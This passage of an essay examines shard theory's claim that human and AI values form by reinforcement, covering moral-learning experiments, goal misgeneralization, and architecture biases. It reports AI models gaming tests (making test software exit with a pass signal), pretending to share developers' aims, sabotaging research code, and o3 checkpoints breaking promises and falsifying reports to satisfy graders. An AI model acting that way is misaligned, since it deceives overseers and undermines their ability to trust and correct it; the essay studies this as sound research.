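Shard theorists could explain this by saying that reward selects a behaviour and repetition then preserves it. Someone who started cooking Sunday lunch for the praise might keep cooking it long after the praise stopped. But this cook would carry on even when the cooking no longer achieved anything, like the child who keeps reaching left after the juice has moved. If many apparent values are habits of this kind, they will generalise to new cases less sensibly than the juice shard does.

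### Moral aversions as learned values

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman applied reinforcement learning to morality. He proposed that people judge actions with two systems. A model-based system predicts what an action would lead to in the current situation. A model-free system gives the action itself a value, based on how such actions have turned out on average. A child who shoves a friend out of the sandbox sees the friend cry, and after this happens enough times, shoving feels wrong before the child has thought about its effects.

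This would explain why people recoil from actions they know are harmless. Cushman and others have asked people to perform or imagine simulated violence, such as pointing a prop gun at an actor's face and pulling the trigger, and many dislike it. The model-based system predicts that nobody will be hurt, so the aversion presumably comes from elsewhere. The idea is close to shard theory.

The gun is an awkward example, though, because hardly anyone has shot a person and learned from the result. The aversion might generalize from smaller harms, such as the shove in the sandbox. It might equally come from films and parental warnings, or from an inborn dislike of threatening a face. Only generalizing from smaller harms would be reinforcement in Cushman's sense.

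*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues) tested the learning more directly. People relied more on the model-free system when learning to avoid harming someone else than when learning to avoid harm to themselves. How much they did so varied with their moral judgements. This supports the view that concern for others draws on simple reinforcement, at least where the harm is immediate and the learner can see which action caused it.

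### Learning from the outcomes of moral choices

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports the most thorough experiments on whether outcomes change people's moral choices. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a count of costs and benefits favoured the other. In one, the participant is climbing a rope ladder out of a sinking ferry, and a man frozen with fear is blocking everyone below. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the others escape.

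After each choice, participants read what happened. For half of them, chosen at random, cost–benefit reasoning always worked out well. If they pushed the man, the others got out, and if they didn't, everyone below drowned. For the rest, following the rule always worked out well. If they refused to push, the man soon fell by himself and the others escaped. If they pushed, he caught his foot and brought the ladder down with him.

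In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% over the 13 dilemmas when that option worked, and fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule worked. Every dilemma was new, and they involved different rules, including those against killing, fraud and cruelty to animals, so participants were not just learning how to handle one kind of situation. To look for effects outside the dilemmas, the researchers then gave participants a questionnaire on whether it is right to harm some people to help more, and asked them to divide £200 between two charities. One promoted trials that deliberately infect volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other funded conventional medical research. Effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

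| Experiment | Participants | Effect on the questionnaire | Effect on donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 0.56 | Not measured |
| 2 | 380 | 0.42 | £98 against £87 to the infection trials (0.17) |
| 3 | 834 | 0.52 | No clear effect across all participants |
| 4 | 727 | Clear among people who had learned about strategies | Clear among the same people |

Participants in the fourth experiment answered the questionnaire and made their donations about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, so it is unlikely that they were just trying to please the experimenters. The learning therefore carried over, but mainly in people whose choices suggested that they had learned about a general strategy. Maier and colleagues estimated that 85% to 93% of participants learned this way when cost–benefit reasoning worked, but only 28% to 42% when following rules worked.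 Most people in the rules condition seemed to have learned something narrower, about whether it is better to act or to do nothing. This may be because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas there are many rules.

Maier and colleagues take their results as support for the view that experience shapes morality, but the results support the first premise less well than that suggests, because participants may have changed their beliefs and kept their values. Someone who wanted from the start to save as many passengers as possible would push the man only in a world where pushing works. Participants' estimates of how likely each option was to end well shifted in the expected direction. Their feelings about firing a prop gun did not differ between the two conditions, although Cushman's account implies that people punished for breaking rules should have disliked it more. Maier and colleagues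 themselves argue that such questionnaires measure which strategy people rely on, rather than what they ultimately care about.

The rewards in these experiments also differed from sugar. Participants read a paragraph about a hypothetical outcome, such as passengers drowning or being rescued, and judged for themselves how good or bad it was. In the researchers' theory, that judgement is the reward. The experiments can show how people who already care about drowning passengers learn to act on that concern, but not how the concern arose.

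Two other projects bear more directly on where values come from. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* used feedback to teach people arbitrary moral rules, unconnected to any principle they already held, and participants settled on the approved response within 30 trials. Feedback can thus easily teach people a rule, although they may learn which answer counts as correct without coming to care about it. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people learn whose welfare to consider in much the same way as the baby learns about pouches. If taking strangers into account leads to better results than expected, as it often does in a market, people give strangers' welfare more weight in later decisions. So far the researchers have tested the idea on simulated agents.

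### Goals, imitation and argument

Critics with a background in neuroscience say that shard theory describes conditioning quite well but leaves out much of human learning. Their main example is explicit goals. A dieter who sees a cake feels drawn to it because cake has been rewarding before, but can also remember the diet and look away. In 2002 Corbetta and Shulman distinguished two brain networks for attention, one that directs it according to a person's goals and one that interrupts when something striking appears. The critics think conscious planning works like the goal-directed network. In their view, it combines lessons from many situations and can overrule a habit even where that habit has always been rewarded.

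In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) proposes how such overarching goals arise. In this theory, the brain starts with innate "basic values" such as food, affection and admiration, and learns which actions lead to them in which contexts. It then infers which general rule would best serve those values across all contexts, and adopts that rule as an end in itself. Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who might have chosen conquest because it brought him admiration in most of the places he went. Once he has chosen it, he pursues it everywhere, so in the palace he rallies the nobles for war even though this has only a 0.4 chance of being rewarding and drinking has a 0.6 chance.

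Reward still matters in this account, because conquest became the value by promising the most reward. But an inference over many contexts created that value, and it applies even where conquest has never brought reward. By contrast, a shard for conquest should be weakest in the palace, where luxury brought more reward. Rigoli's theory is as speculative as the juice example, so it doesn't refute shard theory, but it shows that someone can start from the same innate rewards and arrive at values that are not tied to situations.

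Imitation and testimony pose a different difficulty because they can supply a value before the learner has had any relevant reward. A child in an observant Jewish or Muslim family may grow up disgusted by pork without ever having tasted it. Much of what adults plan their lives around, such as careers, causes and religious duties, first reached them through other people's words and example. In Maier's experiments, everything the participants learned about consequences came from written stories. The researchers suggest that novels and films teach in the same way. *Robin Hood* rewards readers for sympathizing with rule-breaking, and *Les Misérables* shows at length what rule-breaking can lead to.

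Moral argument can change people's responses even when they see no outcome, real or fictional. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which people became more sensitive to moral norms after thinking about the reasons for their answers, but not after thinking about their intuitions. No one rewarded the participants for reaching a particular conclusion. Still, the experiments measured answers given shortly after reflection, which may have brought out norms that people already held.

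### Whether reward explains these too

Defenders of shard theory reply that reward shapes all of these abilities. A toddler who copies adults gets fed, praised and understood, so copying becomes a habit. A child who talks a parent into a second biscuit learns to value persuasive argument. On this view, goals are plans made by a planner that years of reward have trained.

Some evidence about attention supports the reply. Anderson and colleagues (2016) had people search for coloured circles, some of which earned money. The colours that had earned money began to catch people's attention immediately, especially in those who released more dopamine. But attention also affects which outcomes people learn from. According to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Lieder, people learn to give distant others more consideration when they attend to how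 their own past actions affected those people. Two people with the same rewards could therefore learn different values if only one of them noticed the effects on strangers.

Read broadly, the reply means only that reward contributed at some point to every ability through which a person acquires values. That is probably true, but almost no evidence could count against it, since everyone who imitates or reasons has at some time benefited from doing so. Read narrowly, the reply means that a person's values depend on which particular thoughts were rewarded. This narrower claim can be tested, and the first premise depends on it.

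Suppose researchers give one randomly chosen group an argument for caring about farmed fish, and give another group several small rewarding experiences of looking after fish. Months later they observe both groups in restaurants, in shops and when giving to charity. On the narrow reading, the argument should work mostly through concerns that reward has already built, so it should have more effect on people who grew up with pets. Its effect should also fade in situations where acting on it brings no reward. If the argument works equally well for people with different histories and in every setting, at least one value can form without the reinforcement that shard theory describes. Maier's method of randomly assigning outcomes is a good start on such a test, but its longest follow-up so far is a few hours.

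The broad reading would protect the premise but remove most of its practical use. If reward teaches children to imitate, and they then get their values by imitation, knowing the rewards is little help in predicting those values. A developer who faithfully reproduced the rewards would have built a good imitator, whose values would depend on whom it imitated.

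## Situation-bound values in trained networks

The second premise, that artificial networks form values by reinforcement as people do, is easier to test than the first, because researchers choose every reward a network receives and can later look inside it and change what they find. If shard theory is right, a trained network should pursue things that were present when it earned reward, such as a coin or a piece of cheese, rather than the reward itself. It should also have several such pursuits, each strongest in situations like those where it was rewarded.

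### Game-playing agents

Early evidence comes from small networks that played video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to run and jump past obstacles towards a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still cleared the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it to pursue a different goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

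In another of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake and not just as a means to reward, much as a miser pursues money.

Any theory of learning would predict some failures like these, because the coin and the end of the level always coincided in training. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it. The experiments still show that an agent can become good at earning a reward without pursuing what its designers meant to reward. Proponents of shard theory make the same claim about people and sugar.

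When two goals coincide in training, which one an agent learns depends on its inductive biases. Brown and Young (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, in over 100 arrangements, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one driver of the agents' behaviour in the unfamiliar environments. A person playing the coin game would probably guess that the coin mattered, but the agent had never seen money. So even if networks and people form values by the same process, they may come to value different things.

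### A pull towards cheese

Langosco's group also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner.

Turner's group examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, and found that its choice depended on the situation. For example, it was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the point where the two routes split.

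About halfway through its processing, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel is a rough 16-by-16 map of the maze, so there are 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they used this knowledge to change the agent's behaviour in two ways.

The researchers first ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference in activations to represent what the cheese adds to the network's processing. When they subtracted this difference while the agent was moving through the maze, the agent behaved much as if the cheese were not there and headed for the corner. They then raised the activations in the cheese channels at a square they chose, which often drew the agent to that square. In some mazes, changing one of the 32,768 activations was enough. But their control was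 only partial, and the agent was easier to draw to squares near its usual route to the corner.

This study has come closer to finding a shard than any other study of a game-playing agent. The network had at least two influences on its behaviour, each stronger in some situations than in others, and the researchers could remove one and leave the other working. That counts against one possibility Millidge raised, that a network might be a single tightly coupled circuit with no separate part to call a shard.

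It is less clear whether the researchers changed what the network valued. The eleven channels tracked where the cheese was, so altering them may have given the network a false belief about its location without changing the network's attraction to cheese. A baby will likewise turn around if it wrongly believes there is juice behind it. To isolate the value, researchers would have to make the network indifferent to cheese that it could still locate. The study also covered only one network, with one kind of reward. Turner later said that he had not empirically confirmed some of his basic suspicions.

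### Cheating that spread

Large language models are a harder test, because they know a great deal about the world before their first reward. They can also reward hack, or get a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For instance, a model asked to write a program might make the test software exit early with a signal that every test has passed.

MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat like this. They took a model trained only to predict text and taught it some ways to cheat, either through specially written documents or in the prompt. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers'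 aims, although nobody had rewarded it for any of this. It sometimes tried to sabotage the study's own code while working on it.

A simple version of shard theory would not predict such a wide spread. The rewards came only from coding tasks, so the model should have learned to cheat at coding and changed little otherwise. One explanation is that it had learned from human writing that people who cheat also tend to deceive, so rewarding the cheating strengthened a whole character. A shard theorist can say that the rewards strengthened a broad thought, such as "rules don't apply to me", instead of a narrow one about ending the tests. But nobody would have known how broad the thought was without seeing the result.

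The next stage of the experiment fits the theory better. The researchers gave the model standard safety training, which rewarded answers that people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks. The learner in the helping example had a milder version of this problem, because all its rewards came from children it could see. However, a model that had learned which kinds of conversation its trainers grade would show the same split for a very different motive.

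MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies. They could stop the cheating itself, make the safety training more varied, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this task. With the third remedy, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread into other kinds of misbehaviour.

The study's best evidence for shard theory's account of learning is that two models took the same kind of action and earned the same kind of reward, but learned different lessons because the task was framed differently. Turner similarly argued, against behaviourism, that the effect of a reward depends on the thought that came before it. To reproduce a human education, a developer would therefore have to match how a child understands each reward, as well as the reward itself.

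Other researchers have found that cheating spreads less dramatically to other misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 reproduction by Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, using open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. These models cheated consistently but misbehaved less consistently in other ways. The same article reports cheating without gross misbehaviour in models that learned by reinforcement alone, so the documents about cheating may have contributed to Anthropic's result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* notes that a model deliberately built to misbehave is more informative if a real system could plausibly arise the same way.

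### The case for and against reward as the goal

These experiments do not show whether a trained system might come to pursue reward itself. Turner argues that it need not. His argument about the baby depends on it having no concept of a reward signal for credit assignment to strengthen. He has extended the argument to AI with a hypothetical robot that developers reward for approaching diamonds.

Early in its training, the robot does best by noticing diamonds and moving towards them, so a diamond shard forms. The developers also penalize it for approaching other shiny objects, while it is still too simple to know that it is in training. As it becomes more capable, the diamond shard keeps bringing it reward, which strengthens the diamond concept and leaves little reinforcement for a competing concept. By the time it understands its own training, it wants diamonds and avoids anything that would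 make it want them less. Turner accepts that the robot may also have a shard for reward, but expects that shard to stay weak.

The story requires the robot to want diamonds before it understands reward. But a language model learns about reinforcement learning, test software and exam technique from text before it receives its first reward, so from the start reward can strengthen thoughts about what the grader will look for.

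The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan gave a different reason for doubt in a 2022 critique of shard theory. Training selects for whatever earns reward across all the training tasks. Many things may coincide with reward in a single task, as the right-hand end of the level did with the coin, but very few do so every time across thousands of varied tasks. A model that pursues an imperfect stand-in for reward will therefore lose points somewhere compared with one that pursues reward directly. Chan agrees that systems do not always end up pursuing reward, but considers reward a decent first approximation of what they pursue.

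One commenter objected that developers don't want reward hacking and will choose training methods that avoid it. Chan answered that developers have to judge the results by some second measure, such as a separate test. They then keep the models that do well on both, so a model that aims at high scores still has an advantage.

*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* includes a contributor who expects smarter systems to pursue reward. This argument relies on the systems' intelligence rather than on selection. People, who understand reward, sometimes seem to pursue it directly when they do something just for fun. The contributor suggests that developers might at least delay the shift toward pursuing reward.

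The dispute is harder to settle because "pursuing reward" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three kinds of AI: one that wants a high score on its current task, one that wants training to reinforce each of its actions, and one that wants developers to deploy it, whatever its score. All three might behave well under supervision but differently elsewhere, and an experiment designed to detect only the first may miss the other two.

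### Measuring reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to measure the first kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. A reward-seeker and a model that serves its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to make the grader's rewards conflict with what users want.

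Stating the conflict in the prompt does not work well, because models recognize it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore taught models about the conflict through further training. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of generated documents, such as style guides and news articles, from a fictional world in which the grader rewards code with double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

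They had first tried teaching only one party's preference, but this gave misleading results. A model that learned what the grader rewarded could assume that users wanted the same, and adopt the style to please them. With opposed preferences, it can't please both. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f),

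where f is a feature such as double quotation marks and R is how often the copy's code has it. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

A feature that is already very common can't become much more common, so the researchers usually compare log-odds instead of the raw rates. They replace each rate p with ln(p / (1 − p)) before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 59%.

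To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

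They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model, all from a run meant to improve the model's abilities, without safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This growth was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little.

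The most striking results came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then turned out to need that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
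|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy in the 87% condition before it had seen any of the documents, so it was already behaving as if finishing was what counted. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, gave a similar result.

The trend could also have arisen if later checkpoints favoured the grader no more than earlier ones but had absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined both explanations and concluded that neither adequately accounts for it.

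They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. According to the shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, this difference matches Redwood's view that the Kimi model had taken up cheating less fully.

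*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce it, or perhaps o3's training was unusual. Researchers can't yet tell, because they have measured this in very few training runs.

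Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from a model's internals, similar to that from the cheese experiment. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. At least some of its success in training therefore depended on thinking about the grader.

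### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 results cover one training run. To predict what other runs will produce, researchers need a theory of how training makes a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce one, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures on a trait, and they have tested it on several models and training set-ups. They intend it as a shared framework for testing arguments that, like Chan's, have so far been mostly qualitative.

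The basic idea of selection is easiest to see in an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how genes spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, to track traits that the reward function does not target. In its general form it is

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

For a language model, z can be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average z̄ is the share of responses with the trait. The factor by which training makes a response more or less common is w, and its average is w̄. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if responses with the trait tend to have a higher w. The second term covers changes from sources other than selection.

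Suppose 10% of a model's responses involve thinking about the grader. These score 0.8 points on average and the rest 0.5, and training makes responses more common in proportion to their points. The mean score w̄ is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53, and the covariance is 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.027. If the second term is zero, the share of responses that involve thinking about the grader rises by 0.027 / 0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to 15%. After ten such rounds it is 92%. Thinking about the grader spreads because it is correlated with higher scores, whether or not anyone intended to reward it.

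A numerical example can also illustrate Chan's argument that varied tasks favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model can earn reward either with a trick that works in only one kind of task or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them. Each round of training multiplies the odds of either habit by 1.1 if that habit works on the round's task. Training lasts 60 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, and the habit of working out what the grader rewards starts out a hundredth as common as each trick.

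| Kinds of task | Rounds that strengthen each trick | Rounds that strengthen the grader habit | Odds of the grader habit relative to a trick, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 1.7 |

The amount of training is the same in every row, but with ten kinds of task the initially rare habit overtakes the tricks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more task variety it needs to dominate, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

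The table assumes that the grader habit carries over completely from one kind of task to another, which may not happen in real networks. It also leaves out another habit that works everywhere, which is doing what the user wants. Variety in the tasks should favour that habit just as much. The grader habit does better only in tasks where the grader rewards something else, such as a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Variety alone therefore removes narrow tricks but doesn't determine which general strategy replaces them. That may depend on how often the grading is wrong and which strategy was more common at the start.

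### What reward-seeking would mean for the parallel with humans

Some reward-seeking is compatible with the second premise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. They suggest the same model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. Shard theorists could call this a grader shard, strongest where thinking about the grader used to lead to reward. Similarly, a pupil may study French only for the marks and still care about football for its own sake.

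A person comes to care about a friend, but a model that sought reward in every situation would learn only that the grader rewards friendliness. Human-like rewards, which the fourth premise requires, would then teach it what humans find rewarding without making it value those things. It might be as kind as a person when it expected a grader to check, but its training would give little reason to expect kindness otherwise.

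Human experience is extremely varied, so if variety favours reward-seeking, something must limit reward-seeking in people. Turner's explanation may be part of the answer, since children form attachments years before they learn that brains have reward circuits. A language model's grader is much easier to discover, because tests and scores are often visible in the task. In this respect, a grader is more like a schoolteacher than like the brain's response to sugar, and children do learn to work for a teacher's approval.

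Developers therefore face a difficult choice about how varied to make safety training. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, more varied safety training stopped the model from behaving well in chats but badly elsewhere, as someone who wants human-like generalization would hope. But a model that had got better at recognizing what graders reward might improve in the same way. Developers can't distinguish these explanations by testing for good behaviour alone. They would also need to check, as the o3 study did, whether the good behaviour continues when the model believes that its grader rewards something else.

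## Architecture: whether different networks with the same training generalize alike

The evidence so far comes from brains and a few kinds of artificial network. Applying it to a network with a different architecture requires the third premise, that changing the architecture makes little difference to a learner's values if reward and experience stay the same.

In a 2022 critique, Lawrence Chan summarized this part of shard theory as the claim that value formation is "very path dependent and relatively architecture independent". Path dependence means that early events can have lasting effects. Chan gives the example of a simple learner that starts out expecting very little reward from any action. It repeats the first action that earns a reward and never finds out whether another would have earned more.

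Chan explains architecture independence by comparing two common layouts. In a transformer, the layout of current language models, any part of the input can directly affect the processing of any other part. A convolutional network, developed for images, applies small filters that each cover one neighbourhood of the input at a time. Under architecture independence, large enough networks of both kinds would end up with qualitatively similar values if they were trained on the same data in the same order. The networks must be large enough because one too small to recognize a child can't learn to care about children. Chan called the claim very controversial because many researchers hope to get more human-like values by designing networks with better inductive biases.

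### The argument from the richness of data

Pope defended the premise in 2023 in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who considers it nearly certain that AI will end humanity, had described the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope thinks the range of minds that developers could build is much narrower, because few learning processes work well and those that do are simple. A programmer can write a small transformer and its learning rule in a few hundred lines of code, whereas a large transformer learns from trillions of words. Because data contain so much more information than learning processes do, Pope expects data to account for more of the differences between minds.

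Pope offers several pieces of evidence. Researchers designed the transformer for language, but with almost no changes it also learned to recognize images, play games and process sound. When a person loses a sense, the brain uses the idle regions for other tasks. Researchers have connected parts of networks from separate training runs and found that the parts work together. They have also trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network that has nearly 30 million. Pope takes these last results as signs that similar training leads to similar networks.

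The evidence supports a narrower claim than the premise, which requires different layouts to learn the same thing from the same data. The transformer's versatility shows that one layout can learn very different things from different data, and the networks that researchers joined together had the same or similar layouts.

A learning process can also be simple to describe and still strongly influence the result. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears that it is a "blick". A learner that favours shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", and one that favours colour will conclude that it means "blue object". Seeing more blue triangles would not settle the disagreement, because every blue triangle fits both meanings.

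### Three learners with one history

The same thing can happen with a value, as in the helping example. The original learner had one input for a visible face and another for a known need, and three face-to-face rewards also made it more likely to help children it couldn't see. Suppose a different learner gets the same three rewards but has a single input, which is on only when a face and a need occur together. The weight of that input rises from 0 to 0.50, then 0.88, then 1.17, so the learner helps a visible child with probability sigmoid(1.17), or 0.76. For an unseen child the input is off, so the probability stays at 0.5, the same as before training.

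The table also includes the learner with a single input for need, and adds a later stage in which each learner earns ten more rewards, all for helping unseen children.

| The learner's inputs | Helps a visible child after three rewards | Helps an unseen child after three rewards | Helps an unseen child after ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face; a need | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| A need | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
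| A face and a need together | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The learners in the last two rows behave identically throughout the face-to-face training, because each has one weight that grows by the same amounts. They would also behave identically in any test with visible children, even though one has learned to help children in need and the other has learned to help only those it can see.

The ten extra rewards almost remove the difference between the learners in the first two rows. They don't help the learner in the last row, which has no active input for them to strengthen. A large network has an advantage because it can form new features when its old ones don't fit, but this only helps once it has earned rewards for helping unseen children.

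### Grammar with the deciding examples left out

McCoy and colleagues based a larger version of the blick problem on English grammar. To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A learner who has heard only simple sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary (a helping word such as "do" or "does") or to move the first auxiliary. For "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the main-verb rule correctly moves "do", but the first-auxiliary rule moves "don't". The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that decide between the rules, yet all learn the main-verb rule, so they must have an innate bias towards grammatical structure.

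The researchers trained 100 copies of each of several architectures, leaving out of the training data every sentence that would show which rule was correct. In another task, the network put verbs into the present tense and could make each verb agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. The table shows how often the typical copy followed grammatical structure on sentences where the rules gave different answers.

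| Layout | Information about grammatical structure | Questions | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads word by word | None | 1% | 4% |
| Reads word by word | Correct, as brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Combines words in a tree | Incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |
| Combines words in a tree | Correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The training data fit both rules, and the network's layout largely determined which one it learned. However, a tree layout was not enough by itself. The only network that consistently generalized as English speakers do also needed the correct tree for every sentence, so it had a good deal of grammatical knowledge built in.

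Changes with no obvious connection to grammar also affected how the networks generalized. LSTMs and GRUs are two designs for the memory of a word-by-word network, and engineers often treat them as interchangeable. With one kind of attention (a mechanism for looking back at earlier words), the typical GRU followed the main-verb rule in 78% of the test questions and the typical LSTM in 5%. Part of the reason seems to be that a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory within fixed limits. Imposing such limits on the LSTM raised its figure to 43%, and removing them from the GRU lowered its figure to 54%. The researchers suggest that unlimited numbers make it easier to count words, which favours a rule based on word order. If values are as sensitive to architecture, a routine technical change could alter how a model extends them to new cases.

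But training data could override these biases. When the data included sentences that distinguished between the possible question rules, the word-by-word and tree networks both learned whichever rule the data supported and began 100% of their questions with the right word. The networks were also tiny, with a vocabulary of 75 words. Current language models have no grammatical trees built in, yet they form such questions correctly after training on far more words than any child hears.

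### When more data settle the matter

A result from statistics helps explain why data remove some differences between learners but not others. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that AI developers need to understand how data shape a network's internal structure.

The result comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. In his theory, a learner balances how well a solution fits the examples against how complex the solution is. With many examples, its preference for a simple solution over a complex but more accurate one is roughly

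preference = (λ_complex − λ_simple) ln n − (L_simple − L_complex) n.

Here n is the number of examples, L is a solution's average error per example, and λ is its complexity. A positive result favours the simpler solution. Because n grows much faster than ln n, the result favours the more accurate solution once there are enough examples.

The complexity λ reflects how efficiently a network can implement a solution, so it can differ between architectures. Suppose that in both architecture A and architecture B, the simple solution has a complexity of 10 and makes an extra error of 0.01 per example. The accurate solution has a complexity of 30 in A but 15 in B.

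| Examples | Preference in layout A | Preference in layout B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 (simple) | 25 (simple) |
| 10,000 | 84 (simple) | −54 (accurate) |
| 30,000 | −94 (accurate) | −248 (accurate) |

The architectures learn different things from the same 10,000 examples, but with 30,000 they learn the same thing. If more data usually had this effect, Pope's confidence in data would be justified.

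But if both solutions fit the examples equally well, the error term disappears and only the complexity term is left. More data of the same kind then strengthen each layout's bias. This happens to the learners who see only blue triangles, or only visible children. It is also usually the case with values, because developers care most about situations that training didn't include.

So the third premise depends less on how much data a learner gets than on whether the data distinguish between the values it might form. A few examples that do can make a large difference, as they did in the coin game. But a developer can add such examples only after thinking of the wrong value the network might otherwise learn.

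The theory describes an ideal statistical learner, and ordinary training doesn't always reach the same solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say the theory has still proved a useful guide in experiments to how structure develops in networks.

### Vision, where different layouts converge

The best support for the premise comes from research on vision. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people at picking the odd one out of three pictures. More than 5,000 people had given 1.46 million answers. People disagree about many of the sets, so even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of the answers. The researchers took each network's answer to be the picture it represented as least like the other two.

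Agreement with people varied substantially among networks with the same architecture but different training objectives. It was similar among networks with the same objective but different architectures, even though some classified images much better than others. Network size made no difference. The networks that came closest to people were trained on larger and more varied image collections, or on pictures paired with text. After a simple adjustment fitted to human answers, these networks matched 60% to 61.5% of people's choices.

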